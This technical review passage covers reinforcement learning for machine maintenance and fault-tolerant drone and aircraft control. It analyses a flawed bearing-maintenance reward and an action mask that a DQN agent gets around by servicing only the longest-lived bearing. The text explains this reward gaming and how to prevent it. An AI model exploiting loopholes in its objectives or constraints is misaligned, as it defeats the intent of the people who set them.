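For penalties of 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000, this gives 8,134, 10,534, 13,534 and 37,534. These are exactly DQN's scores.

Keeping all six bearings running for 8,000 steps costs about 48,000 before the crew has done anything. Each service adds 25 but saves 1, because the bearing stops for that step. The planner's total of 49,176 thus corresponds to 49 services. Letting everything fail is cheaper than the planner's policy whenever

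$$7{,}534 + 6c_f < 49{,}176$$

which means any penalty below about 6,940. Four of the five penalties in the experiment were below that figure.

DQN's policy was optimal at those four penalties. As the penalty rises, the longest-lived bearing is the first worth saving. It needs two services to last the whole episode, for a total cost of 8,048, whereas letting it fail costs 2,803 plus the penalty. Saving it is therefore cheaper only when the penalty exceeds 5,245. The shortest-lived bearing needs 15 services, and saving it is cheaper only when the penalty exceeds 7,845.

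The formula has this effect because it penalizes running a bearing but not losing one. Each working bearing subtracts 1 from the reward per step and adds nothing to it. When a bearing fails, that penalty stops, and the formula does not penalize the lost output. All six bearings have failed by step 2,803, and the plant stands idle without penalty for the remaining 5,197 steps.

Discounting favours servicing in this problem because it also shrinks future running costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, servicing a bearing just before it fails costs about 125, made up of 25 for the service and about 100 for all later running. An agent that had fully solved the discounted problem would therefore have serviced the bearings at every penalty of 500 or more.

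DQN did not, and one reason may be how the researchers chose the final network. They saved a copy every 200 episodes, tested the copies and kept the one with the lowest total undiscounted cost. At penalties up to 5,000, a copy that never serviced anything would have a lower total cost than any copy that had learned to maintain the bearings.

The runs with larger training penalties support this. An agent whose penalty of 1,000 is multiplied by ten for training learns from the same rewards as an agent with an ordinary penalty of 10,000. The two settings differ only in the penalty used to test the saved copies, yet PPO averaged 3.9 failures with the first and 1.2 with the second. The difference is not conclusive with three runs per setting, but it suggests that the selection step discarded some of the more careful policies.

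At a penalty of 10,000, the learned policies really were worse. Maintenance then cost much less than never servicing (49,176 against 67,534), but DQN still let an average of 5.7 bearings fail and PPO 1.2. The cost formula cannot explain these failures, so the agents must have failed to learn.

Exploration is a likely cause for DQN. Early in training it picks at random among seven actions, so it services each bearing about once every seven steps and none of them ever gets near failure. Later only 5% of its actions are random, but these still service each bearing about once every 140 steps. Without any other servicing, that would reduce failures from six per episode to roughly one, and the two longest-lived bearings would almost never fail. DQN learns from batches of 64 steps drawn from a memory of 50,000, so fewer than one batch in a hundred would contain a failure, while nearly every batch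 early on would contain the penalty for servicing.

The threshold rule's score also looks wrong. A cost of 231,336 implies 7,639 services in 8,000 steps. A rule that serviced each bearing when a quarter of its life was left would need about 65 services and cost about 49,600, less than 1% above the planner's cost. The program probably kept sending the crew to bearings that did not need service. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that planning costs less than a simple rule.

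### How the agent got around the mask

The mask prevented the agent from doing nothing when a bearing was close to failure, but the agent could still choose which bearing to service. At the lowest penalty, DQN with the mask had five failures and a cost of 33,703 in every run. This is exactly the cost of a policy that services the longest-lived bearing whenever the mask requires a service and leaves the other five to fail.

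The number of services also matches the 853 implied by the cost. The mask is active for 850 steps while the five shorter-lived bearings approach failure, and the surviving bearing then needs three services of its own. The agent obeyed the mask at every step, and the crew spent hours servicing the one bearing that did not need it.

A stricter mask could let the agent service a bearing only when that bearing is due. This would close the loophole, but the agent would then behave much like the threshold rule and have little left to learn.

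Masking is a more natural choice when it removes only impossible actions. In *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned policy plans the order in which a spacecraft visits viewpoints around an orbiting object. Before each move, the mask gives zero probability to any viewpoint the spacecraft cannot reach with its remaining fuel. A separate limit, of a kind described below, handles the risk of entering a forbidden zone. The mask still relies on an estimate of the spacecraft's position, and actual fuel use can differ from the plan by a few percent.

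### Checking the reward before training

A designer can find the flaw in the bearing formula without training an agent. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose several checks that can be done on paper. One is to see whether the reward function ranks two outcomes the way people easily would. For the bearings, the two outcomes could be a plant that runs all day and a plant that is down for most of it. At any penalty below 6,940, the formula gives the better score to the plant that is down.

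Knox and colleagues applied the check to nine published reward functions for self-driving cars, comparing a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine scored the crash higher. They then calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked scored better. Under the strictest function, that rate was still about 2,000 times their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

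Knox and colleagues also check for missing outcomes, because an agent has no incentive to account for anything the reward leaves out. The bearing formula omits lost output. They object to the term "reward hacking" as well, since it implies the agent is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed objective. That objection fits DQN's results at the four lower penalties.

The same check is useful for controllers. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MAVEN*, trained a policy to fly drones quickly between waypoints, even with a weakened rotor. At each step the drone earns ten times the reduction in its squared distance to the next waypoint, measured in metres. It has reached the waypoint once it is within 1 metre. Starting 3 metres away, it earns

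$$10 \times (3^2 - 1^2) = 80$$

apart from a tiny deduction for jerky commands. The penalty for a crash is 10. A drone that reaches one waypoint and then crashes scores about 70, while one that hovers safely scores about 0.

The main deterrent to crashing is that it ends the episode, so the drone loses the rewards from any later waypoints. New waypoints keep appearing in training, so this loss can be far larger than the crash penalty of 10. Its effect on the agent depends on the discount factor, which is missing from the paper's list of training settings. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a factor of 0.99 would give the agent an effective planning horizon of about one second. On a course with a final waypoint, the deterrent would vanish once the drone reached it, because there would be no later rewards to lose. Anyone reusing this reward function for a single short flight would need a larger crash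 penalty.

Knox and colleagues note that if the collision penalty is very large, an agent that still drives badly may learn that never moving is safest. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The temporary penalties only help the agent learn, and the final reward still describes what people want.

This is a form of reward shaping, which usually means adding rewards that guide the agent towards good behaviour. Shaping is safe in the technical sense if it leaves the best policies unchanged, but multiplying a failure penalty by ten can change them. In the bearing problem, raising the penalty from 1,000 to 10,000 changes the best policy from letting everything fail to keeping everything running.

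### Charging for lost output

The most direct remedy is to add a penalty for every step that a bearing is out of action. If nobody services the bearings, they are out of action for a combined 40,466 steps. With a failure penalty of only 100, an added penalty of about 1.02 per step for each failed bearing is enough to give the planner's policy a lower total cost than letting every bearing fail. This added penalty is barely more than the cost of running a bearing, and for most machines the lost output would be worth far more.

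Other maintenance models include a charge for the time a system stays failed. *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information* separates losses that occur once, when a structure fails, from losses that continue until someone restores it. The bearing formula has only the first kind. In the repair problem studied by Tian and Shone, costs rise as a machine deteriorates, and one version adds an extra charge for as long as the machine remains in complete failure, which makes that its most expensive state.

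The penalty for a failed pump still has to reflect the harm the failure does. A spare pump that isn't needed this month can stand idle with little effect, while a failed cooling pump may stop a whole plant. If the designer gives every pump the same penalty, the agent may send the crew to the spare pump first.

### Averaging instead of discounting

Lee and colleagues suggest that future work could avoid discounting by maximising the average reward per step over the long run:

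$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

The average-reward objective suits machines that run indefinitely. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) argues that discounting favours short-term gains in such tasks, and *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) describes discounting as a "crutch" for people who want good long-term performance. However, *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) points out that when the discount factor is close enough to one, any policy that is best under discounting also has the best long-run average.

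Switching to the long-run average cost would make matters worse for the bearings. If the plant ran forever under the same cost formula, the planner's policy would have an average cost of about 6 per step. If every bearing failed, the six penalties would occur once and the cost would be zero from then on, so the long-run average would be zero. Letting every bearing fail would therefore be the best policy, however large the penalty. Averaging would help only if the formula also penalized lost output.

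### Limiting failures instead of pricing them

A designer may not know what a failure is worth but may know how many are acceptable. A constrained MDP allows for this by keeping the reward and the harm separate:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected total reward under policy $\pi$, $J_C$ is the expected total of a separate cost, such as the number of failures, and $d$ is the limit. *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information* sets the cost to 1 when a structure enters the failed state and 0 otherwise, without discounting, to limit the probability that the structure ever fails. With discounting, a failure in year 40 would count for less than one in year 4.

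The usual way to train such an agent is to turn the limit into a price, called a Lagrange multiplier and written $\lambda$:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

Training raises $\lambda$, the penalty per unit of harm, while the policy exceeds the limit, and can lower it when the policy is within the limit. In the bearing problem, $\lambda$ would serve as the failure penalty. Nobody would have to guess that it takes a penalty of 7,845 to make all six bearings worth saving, because training would keep raising $\lambda$ until the failures stopped.

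Raising the failure penalty works only if the agent responds to it. DQN let most of the bearings fail even at a penalty of 10,000, and with a training penalty of 100,000 it still averaged 4.7 failures. If the agent rarely experiences a failure during training, a higher penalty may teach it little. Lee and colleagues left constrained MDPs for future work, so it is unknown how well one would have performed on their problem.

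The limit also applies only to the average number of failures. A limit of 0.1 failures per episode permits one bearing to fail in every ten episodes, but it also permits all six to fail together in one episode out of sixty, which could be much worse for a plant that depends on them.

*SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for setting the limit on average cost at zero when harm is unacceptable. Since the cost cannot be negative, an average of zero means the probability of any violation is zero. The paper objects that a positive limit confuses a safety requirement with a setting that people adjust to help the agent learn. But a limit of zero may be impossible to meet for machines that wear out unpredictably, because even a newly serviced bearing has some chance of failing.

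### Planning for the worst cases

Another option is to limit the average cost of the worst outcomes. This measure is called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use the worst 10% of episodes:

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.1}(C) = \frac{1}{0.1}\int_{0.9}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du$$

where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of episodes do not exceed. With 100 test episodes, it is simply the average of the ten most expensive. Suppose 90 episodes cost nothing and the other ten cost 100 each. The average is 10, which satisfies a limit of 25, but the CVaR is 100.

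Tetteh and Fleming measured this gap for five standard algorithms that limit the average cost. In simulated navigation tasks, where a robot had to reach goals without hitting hazards, the worst tenth of episodes had costs 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. One algorithm met the limit of 25 with a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139 and it earned little reward. Most of the others had mean costs above the limit, because in practice the Lagrangian method does not guarantee that a neural network policy will meet it.

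Stricter constraints did not fix the navigation tasks. The researchers tried four kinds, including some that penalised the worst episodes directly. As the penalties grew, the robots stopped earning reward, but their worst episodes remained far over the limit. In tasks where simulated robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit, several methods brought the worst tenth of episodes within the limit and kept the reward high. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the results differ because of how often the robot can be both safe and successful. A constraint can favour safe, successful episodes only if the policy can produce them reliably.

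Maintenance planning shows a similar pattern. In *Regime-Dependent Value of CVaR in Preventive Maintenance Scheduling under RUL Uncertainty*, Baranowski and Bauer (2026) scheduled repairs for four simulated machines over six periods by checking every possible schedule, without any learning. One planner minimised expected cost, and the other minimised expected cost plus half the CVaR (the average cost in the worst cases). At best, the cautious planner cut the average cost of the worst tenth of cases by 13.4%, with almost no increase in the overall average.

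The benefit disappeared when estimates of remaining life became very uncertain, because neither planner could identify the machine that most urgently needed repair. It was also smaller when the crew could repair only one machine per period, because the cautious planner had little room to schedule repairs earlier. An operator in either situation may gain more from better sensors or a second crew than from a more cautious objective.

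Most of this work measures risk over a fixed period. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method for systems that run indefinitely, but the method covers only problems with a finite number of states and actions.

None of these methods would fix the reward formula in the bearing experiment. In the main version of that experiment, wear was perfectly predictable, so a policy of never servicing the bearing earned the same total reward in every episode. The worst tenth of episodes was therefore no worse than the average, and a cautious agent would have had no reason to behave differently.

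### Learning the whole range of outcomes

An ordinary DQN estimates only the average return from each action, which is not enough to calculate CVaR. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the full distribution of returns. In an invented example, repairing a pump now always costs 30, while waiting has a 90% chance of costing 10 and a 10% chance of costing 200, for an average of 29. An agent that compares only averages will wait, but one that estimates the full distribution can compare the worst tenth of outcomes, 30 against 200, and repair the pump.

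Yasuno applied this to three industrial pumps aged about 20 years, 3 years, and 6 months. At each step, the agent could leave each pump alone, repair it or replace it. For each combination of actions, the network estimated 51 quantiles, which are points spread across the range of possible returns. Yasuno trained three versions, called safety-first, balanced and cost-efficient, for 3,000 episodes each.

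The reward avoids the flaw in the bearing formula. At each step, the agent gains 20 points for every pump in normal condition and loses 10 for every pump in abnormal condition, so it keeps losing points while a pump is neglected. Other terms reward suitable repairs and a high share of healthy pumps. These terms overlap with the points for normal condition, and Knox and colleagues warn that such overlap makes it harder to see how much reward each outcome actually brings.

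| Version | Average reward | Stability score | Reported return on investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-first | 7,788 | 95.47% | 3.91 |
| Balanced | 6,538 | 96.66% | 1.45 |
| Cost-efficient | 3,186 | 89.35% | 2.04 |

The first figure in the last column is the agent's reward divided by its maintenance cost (7,891 points divided by 2,016). Yasuno interprets it as $3.91 of value for every dollar spent on maintenance, but the designer chose the weights that determine the points, so doubling the points for a healthy pump would raise the "return" without saving any money. Yasuno also describes the three versions as having different reward scales, which makes their ratios hard to compare. The stability score measures how little the reward varied, so an agent that let the pumps fail in the same way every time could also score well.

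The cost figures are also inconsistent. The safety-first version costs 31% more than the cost-efficient one in one part of the paper and 51% more in another. The results include neither the number of pump failures nor a comparison with an ordinary DQN on the same pumps, so they cannot show whether learning the whole distribution prevented any failures.

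## Controllers trained in simulation to cope with actuator faults

When a drone is damaged, its controller has only a fraction of a second to respond, so researchers train the policy in a simulator, where they can introduce as many faults as they like, and install it once training is finished. Most of this work concerns actuators, the parts that turn commands into motion, such as rotors, rudders and valves.

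### What a weak rotor does to a drone

A four-rotor drone steers only by changing the thrust of its rotors. In their MAVEN study, Zhou and colleagues number the thrusts $u_1$ to $u_4$ around the frame and give the total thrust and the three torques as

$$T = u_1 + u_2 + u_3 + u_4$$

$$\tau_x = \frac{l}{\sqrt{2}}(u_1 + u_2 - u_3 - u_4), \qquad \tau_y = \frac{l}{\sqrt{2}}(-u_1 + u_2 + u_3 - u_4)$$

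$$\tau_z = c\,(u_1 - u_2 + u_3 - u_4)$$

Here $l$ is the length of an arm, and $c$ relates a rotor's thrust to the twist it puts on the frame. The torques $\tau_x$ and $\tau_y$ tilt the drone, and $\tau_z$ turns it about its vertical axis, a motion called yaw. Neighbouring rotors spin in opposite directions, so in a hover their twists cancel.

If one rotor of a hovering quadrotor loses 30% of its thrust, the total thrust falls by only 7.5%, but the resulting tilt is more dangerous. *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure* (2026) simulates a 3 kg drone with arms 0.2 metres long. By these equations, a drone of that size would tip about 17 degrees towards the weak rotor in 0.2 seconds if nothing corrected it. Its yaw would build up about 40 times more slowly.

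A conventional controller uses the same equations in reverse. It calculates the thrust and torques required, then the four rotor commands that would produce them if all the rotors worked properly. If one rotor is weak, a command to climb also tips the drone. Feedback can correct a small tilt after it appears, but a severe fault leaves too little thrust for the correction.

The equations also show how much thrust is left. All three torques are zero only when the four thrusts are equal, so in steady flight the weakest rotor limits the other three. The drone in the MAVEN study can produce thrust of 3.5 times its weight when healthy. If one rotor loses 30% of its maximum thrust, the balanced total falls to 2.45 times the weight. At a 60% loss it is 1.4 times, and at 70% it is 1.05 times, barely enough to hover.

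When one rotor of a quadcopter is weak, the controller can recover some thrust by giving up control of yaw. Each rotor then only has to match the one opposite it, so the weak rotor and its opposite can run low while the other two run high, which keeps the drone level but makes it spin.

### Training only on the healthy machine

One early approach was to train on a healthy aircraft and hope that the policy would tolerate faults. *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control* (Dally and van Kampen, 2022) did this with a detailed simulation of a Cessna Citation 500 business jet. Soft actor-critic also rewards the agent for varying its actions, which encourages exploration. One agent tracked altitude by choosing a pitch angle. A second moved the elevator, ailerons and rudder to reach that angle and the required roll.

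The researchers then simulated six failures without changing the policy. When the ailerons lost 70% of their effect, the agent more than doubled their movement and followed the planned turn almost as well as before. With the rudder jammed at 15 degrees, the aircraft stayed stable and completed its climb, but it had steady errors of about 15 degrees in roll and 5 degrees in pitch. The other tests covered a restricted elevator, a damaged tail, icing and cargo that slid backwards. After the cargo shift, the aircraft had trouble descending.

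The design of the controller may explain part of this tolerance. The agent commands small changes in the position of each control surface, so it can keep adding movement if the aircraft responds too weakly. A fixed-wing aircraft also has some natural stability and several surfaces that can partly compensate for one another, whereas a quadcopter needs all four rotors to control its thrust and three torques independently.

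Only 26% of 27 training runs produced a controller that flew the healthy aircraft within the required error, so the researchers repeated the training until they had a satisfactory one. They also trained separate agents on each failure. In five of the six cases, these agents only matched the one trained on the healthy aircraft or did worse. Dally and van Kampen attribute this to the difficulty of learning to fly a damaged aircraft.

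### One cautious policy

Domain randomisation exposes a single policy to many versions of the machine during training. For a weak rotor, the designer chooses a range of thrust losses, and the simulator draws one at random for each practice flight. The training objective is the average return over all of them:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{f \sim p(f)}\left[J(\pi, f)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the fault, $p(f)$ is the designer's distribution of faults, and $J(\pi, f)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under fault $f$. The policy does not receive $f$ as an input, so domain randomisation is a form of passive fault-tolerant control.

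The drawback is that the right action in a given situation can depend on whether the actuators are faulty. A healthy drone can brake late before a sharp turn, but one with weakened motors would overshoot. A policy that cannot tell which it is flying has to compromise, usually by flying more cautiously.

Zhou and colleagues measured this compromise by varying the drone's mass instead of its thrust. On a course with one sharp turn, a policy trained only for a 260-gram drone finished in 1.54 seconds. A policy trained by domain randomisation on masses from 250 to 500 grams took 2.63 seconds with the same drone. The randomised policy used more than 80% throttle for 47% of the flight, compared with 71% for the single-mass policy. With a 440-gram drone, the randomised policy was just 0.07 seconds slower than a policy trained only for that mass.

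### Inferring the fault from recent motion

The policy can instead estimate the fault from how the drone responds. If the drone keeps tipping towards the same corner whenever it climbs, the rotor there is probably weak. The fault is the hidden state of a partially observable MDP, and the estimate plays much the same role as a maintenance planner's belief about a worn part.

MAVEN does this with a second neural network, called a context encoder. Every hundredth of a second, the drone records what it observed, what it commanded, the reward and what it observed next. The encoder converts each record into a rough estimate of six numbers, together called $z$, and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. It then combines the records $c_1$ to $c_N$ by multiplying the resulting bell curves:

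$$q(z \mid c_1, \dots, c_N) \propto \prod_{n=1}^{N} \Psi(z \mid c_n)$$

Multiplying the curves gives more weight to the more certain estimates. For example, combining two equally uncertain estimates gives their average, with half the variance of either one. The policy receives $z$ along with the drone's current motion and the positions of the next two waypoints.

The encoder learns what the six numbers in $z$ represent during training, which favors values that help predict how the drone's position will change and what reward it will earn. One penalty limits unnecessary detail in $z$, and another keeps $z$ from being the same for every fault. Both networks stay fixed in flight, so the drone adapts only through changes in $z$.

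The multiplication ignores the order of the records, which could be a weakness if a rotor fails in mid-air, because records from before the failure count as much as those from after it. In training, the encoder's memory held up to 256 records, or about 2.6 seconds of flight. A memory of that size would contain a mixture of healthy and faulty data just after a sudden fault, when the drone most needs to respond quickly.

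### MAVEN's tests in simulation and in the air

The fault training covered 20 cases: thrust losses of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% on each of the four rotors. Each case ran on 4,096 simulated drones at once. Training took 7.37 billion steps, equivalent to more than two years of flight, but finished in 53 minutes on a single workstation.

Zhou and colleagues then compared policies on 100 random tracks with five waypoints each. The standard policy had trained only on a healthy drone, and the domain-randomised policy on losses from 0% to 50%.

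| Thrust loss on one rotor | Standard policy | Domain randomisation | MAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 69% | Above 96% | Nearly 100% |
| 45% | 11% | Above 96% | Nearly 100% |
| 60% | 0% | 31% | Above 70% |

At losses of up to 45%, including faults in training was enough to keep the drone flying, and MAVEN's main advantage was speed. At a 60% loss, which was outside the training range, MAVEN also succeeded more often, but it still failed on a substantial minority of tracks. The drone only had to pass within a metre of each waypoint, so this was a weak test of precise flying.

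The researchers also tried training the encoder on the critic's estimates of return instead of on direct predictions. This version also tolerated the faults, but it finished the tracks more slowly at every level of loss. Most of MAVEN's resilience therefore seems to come from using recent history, and training the encoder on direct predictions seems to make it faster.

For the real flights, the researchers replaced one propeller on a 330-gram drone with a smaller one. The three sizes they tested, each on a different rotor, reduced thrust at hover by about 30%, 45% and 70%. With each size, the drone flew one track with five waypoints and one with 13. It completed all six flights with no further training.

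By the earlier calculation, a 70% loss should leave barely enough balanced thrust to hover, yet the drone lost only a little agility. The policy may have let the drone turn, since the reward did not penalise yaw. The 70% figure is also the loss at hover, and a small propeller may lose less at full power because the motor can spin it faster.

The conditions were favourable. A motion-capture system, which tracks the drone from outside, supplied accurate position and attitude, so the policy did not have to cope with onboard sensor errors. The weak propeller was in place before take-off, so these flights did not test a sudden failure. Six successes are also too few to establish reliability, because a policy that failed on one flight in three would still complete six in a row about 9% of the time.

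In a separate test, the researchers did change the drone during flight, attaching magnets while it hovered to raise its mass from 330 to 440 and then 550 grams. It flew the same track at each mass without landing. The real flights took between 1% and 8% longer than the simulated ones, so the sim-to-real gap was small for this drone in this room.

### Adding a learned correction

MAVEN's policy decides how the drone should move and leaves only the control of turning rates and motor speeds to a standard autopilot. Other designs keep a complete conventional controller and train a policy to adjust its output. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation*, started with a PID controller, which reacts to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The policy adds a correction to each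 motor command:

$$u = u_{\text{PID}} + u_{\text{learned}}, \qquad |u_{\text{learned}}| \le 0.2\,|u_{\text{PID}}|$$

Training had two stages. In the first, the simulator gave the drone's true physical parameters to an encoder, which compressed them into a few numbers for the policy. A real drone cannot measure all those parameters, so the second stage trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to reproduce the same numbers from one second of motion and commands. Only the transformer and the policy are needed in flight.

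The simulated faults slowed one motor by 10% to 20%. Thrust depends on the square of rotor speed, so the worst fault cut that rotor's thrust by 36%. The table gives the success rates over 100 random starts for the drone used in training and two others. The middle column gives results for the same policy design with an older type of network to interpret the history.

| Drone | PID alone | Older network | Transformer |
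|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 53% | 86% | 95% |
| Heavier | 55% | 85% | 91% |
| Lighter | 45% | 87% | 96% |

Most of the improvement over PID came from adding any learned correction, and using a transformer gave a smaller, consistent gain. Kim and colleagues tested the drone only in simulation and only while hovering. They counted a flight as successful if the drone stayed within 17 centimetres of its target for at least one second, so a drone that drifted away later could still count as a success.

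The 20% cap limits the policy to adjusting the PID controller's commands, but it provides less protection than it seems to. A motor running 20% slow needs a 25% higher command to reach its intended speed, so the correction alone cannot fully compensate for the worst fault. If the policy wrongly slowed a healthy motor by 20%, it would cause the same 36% loss of thrust as that fault.

The learned part can also act on the control surfaces only indirectly. In *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026), the policy uses the current observation and the three before it to set how quickly an adaptive controller revises its estimates of how the aircraft has changed. The adaptive controller then adds its correction to the baseline command. This keeps more of the conventional structure, but the policy can still cause trouble by making the estimates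 change too quickly or too slowly.

*CAPABLE* (2026) adds a small learned policy to a robot arm controlled by a large pretrained model that takes in images and instructions. The large model stays fixed, while the small policy infers the fault from the arm's recent movements and adjusts each command by at most 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. To test the policy on new faults, the paper excludes failures of certain joints from all training and introduces them only in the evaluation.

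### Estimating the fault first

MAVEN's $z$ is an implicit diagnosis: it changes how the drone flies, but an operator cannot read from it which rotor is weak. Explicit methods estimate the fault in physical terms before the controller responds. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) describes a common model for actuators:

$$u_{\text{applied}} = (I - E)\,u_{\text{commanded}} + u_{\text{bias}}$$

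Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $E$ holds the fraction of effectiveness each actuator has lost, and $u_{\text{bias}}$ is an unwanted constant push. The survey describes FaultNet, in which one network estimates $E$ and $u_{\text{bias}}$ and passes them to a learned controller.

*Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the policy a more detailed description of the fault, specifying which aileron or rudder is stuck and at what angle. It assumes that a separate diagnosis module supplies this information by comparing the commanded and measured positions. The paper notes that an estimator using the aircraft's recent history could replace that module without changing the policy.

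*Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (Wafi, 2026) estimates actuator and sensor faults with an observer, an algorithm that compares measurements with a model's predictions. A DDPG policy helps control the simulated drone. Wafi proves that the estimation error shrinks to zero when faults are constant and there are no disturbances, and stays within a bound when faults change slowly and disturbances are limited. The proof covers only the observer, which uses a model of the drone simplified around hover, so it does not establish that the learned controller is safe.

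The strongest flight evidence on handling a complete rotor failure comes from a system that doesn't use reinforcement learning, described in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The system detects a failed motor by comparing the motor's measured speed with its commanded speed. A lost propeller is harder to detect because the motor still turns. To detect one, the system calculates the thrust the rotor speeds should produce and subtracts the thrust that would explain the drone's measured acceleration. It does the same for torque, then uses the thrust equations to find which rotor is responsible.

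In simulation, the system identified a motor failure in 0.028 seconds and a lost propeller in 0.184 seconds. The longer delay is enough for the 3 kg drone in the earlier example to tilt nearly 50 degrees if it completely loses one rotor and makes no correction.

After the fault is detected, model predictive control sets the failed rotor's thrust to zero and stops trying to control yaw. In one test, the drone steadied its tilt in about three seconds and was then spinning at almost two turns a second. In sets of 20 simulated flights, the system handled 90% of propeller failures and 100% of motor failures, compared with 60% and 70% for an earlier method that also diagnosed the fault first. A real drone with a failed rotor then flew through cluttered rooms and a forest, using onboard sensors and small plates that slowed its spin.

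MAVEN flew fast with a weakened rotor, while Zhou, Wang and colleagues kept a drone navigating after it lost a rotor entirely. Their system isolates a propeller only when the estimated loss exceeds 80% of a rotor's maximum thrust. They note that the same measurements can reveal partial losses, but most of the faults in MAVEN's tests would not cause the system to isolate a propeller.

An explicit estimate lets engineers set alarms, check the diagnosis against a known fault and tell a pilot what has happened, but it depends on an accurate model and a fault that fits the assumed description. A controller that infers faults implicitly can respond to combinations of faults that nobody specified in advance, but engineers cannot easily tell when it has mistaken one fault for another. In either case, the fault must affect the measurements before the controller can respond to it.

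### Faults missing from the simulator

The drop from 96% to 31% under domain randomisation came from a more severe version of a familiar fault. Other faults can be of a different type. A weak rotor still responds to commands, whereas a jammed rudder keeps pushing the aircraft the wrong way. Losing a rotor entirely removes one of the drone's four controls, so the controller has to give up control of some part of the drone's motion.

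*Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* trains a policy to hold altitude on three propellers after the fourth is lost. The goal is to keep the drone in the air long enough to save the hardware and payload. The policy does not control orientation or horizontal position, so the drone could still drift into a building. The tests took place only in simulation.

A faulty sensor is a particular problem for a policy that infers faults from history, because the false readings become part of that history. The policy may then correct for a change in the machine that hasn't happened. The designer can include sensor errors in training, but has to decide which ones.

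Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, trained a policy to turn two simulated wind turbines slightly away from the wind so that the front one would slow the air less for the one behind. A second agent falsified readings of wind, turbine direction and power, within set limits, to reduce output. Training the policy against such agents changed the worst result from a 39% loss of power to a 7.9% gain over turbines that simply faced the wind.

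Training against the false readings also made some policies worse at handling correct ones. The simulation covered only wind speeds between 6 and 7 metres per second, with no turbulence.

In *Wind Turbine Fault-Tolerant Control via Incremental Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Dong and colleagues simulated an actuator fault that made a single turbine's generator torque 5,000 newton-metres too high for one minute. Their controller had a typical power error of about 355 kilowatts, compared with 607 for model predictive control and 806 for the baseline controller. Unlike the drone policies, it was not trained beforehand and learned while the turbine ran.

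Xie and colleagues also halved the reading from the generator's speed sensor, and their controller still tracked the correct speed closely. This may be because the turbine measured rotor speed separately, and the generator turns about 97 times for each turn of the rotor. On a machine without a second measurement of this kind, the controller would have much less information to work with.

Conventional controllers have faced a wider range of faults on real turbine equipment than MAVEN did in its real thrust-loss flights, which covered one kind of fault at three levels of severity. In *Nonlinear Fault Tolerant Control of Wind Turbine Pitch Systems*, Dallabona, Blanke and Papageorgiou (2026) tested 14 controllers on a full-scale hydraulic system of the kind that adjusts the angle of a turbine's blades. Such systems account for about a fifth of turbine failures. The researchers tuned every controller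 in simulation, moved it to the hardware unchanged and introduced 25 faults one at a time, including oil leaks, extra friction, sticky valves and false sensor readings.

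## Controllers that keep learning while the machine runs

A policy trained in simulation normally runs on the real machine with its networks fixed. MAVEN could cope with a weak rotor because it had trained with weak rotors, but it failed more often when the loss of thrust exceeded the range it had trained on. Designers cannot list every way an aircraft might break. Online learning removes the need to do so by updating the model or the policy while the real system is running. The controller measures how the damaged machine responds and uses those measurements to work out its commands.

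The measuring also makes online learning dangerous. The elevator is the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. If it stays still in smooth air, the sensors give the same readings whether it works or not, so the controller has to move it to find out what it does. After a fault, these movements disturb an aircraft that is already hard to control, and the controller chooses them using a model that may be wrong.

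### Fitting a model in flight

Incremental approximate dynamic programming (iADP) is an online method that engineers have flown on a business jet. An early version, in *Incremental approximate dynamic programming for nonlinear flight control design*, controlled a simulated F-16 fighter. The controller repeatedly fits a simple model of how the aircraft is responding, estimates how well its current control law will perform, and uses both to improve that law.

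The full equations of flight are complicated, but over a fraction of a second, small changes in motion depend almost linearly on small changes in the controls:

$$\Delta x_{t+1} \approx F\,\Delta x_t + G\,\Delta u_t$$

Here $\Delta x_t$ is the change in the aircraft's measured motion since the previous step, and $\Delta u_t$ is the change in the control surfaces' positions. The matrix $F$ describes how motion at one step affects motion at the next, and $G$ describes the effect of the control surfaces. A fault that weakens the elevator shrinks its entries in $G$, and a fault that reverses the elevator's effect changes their sign.

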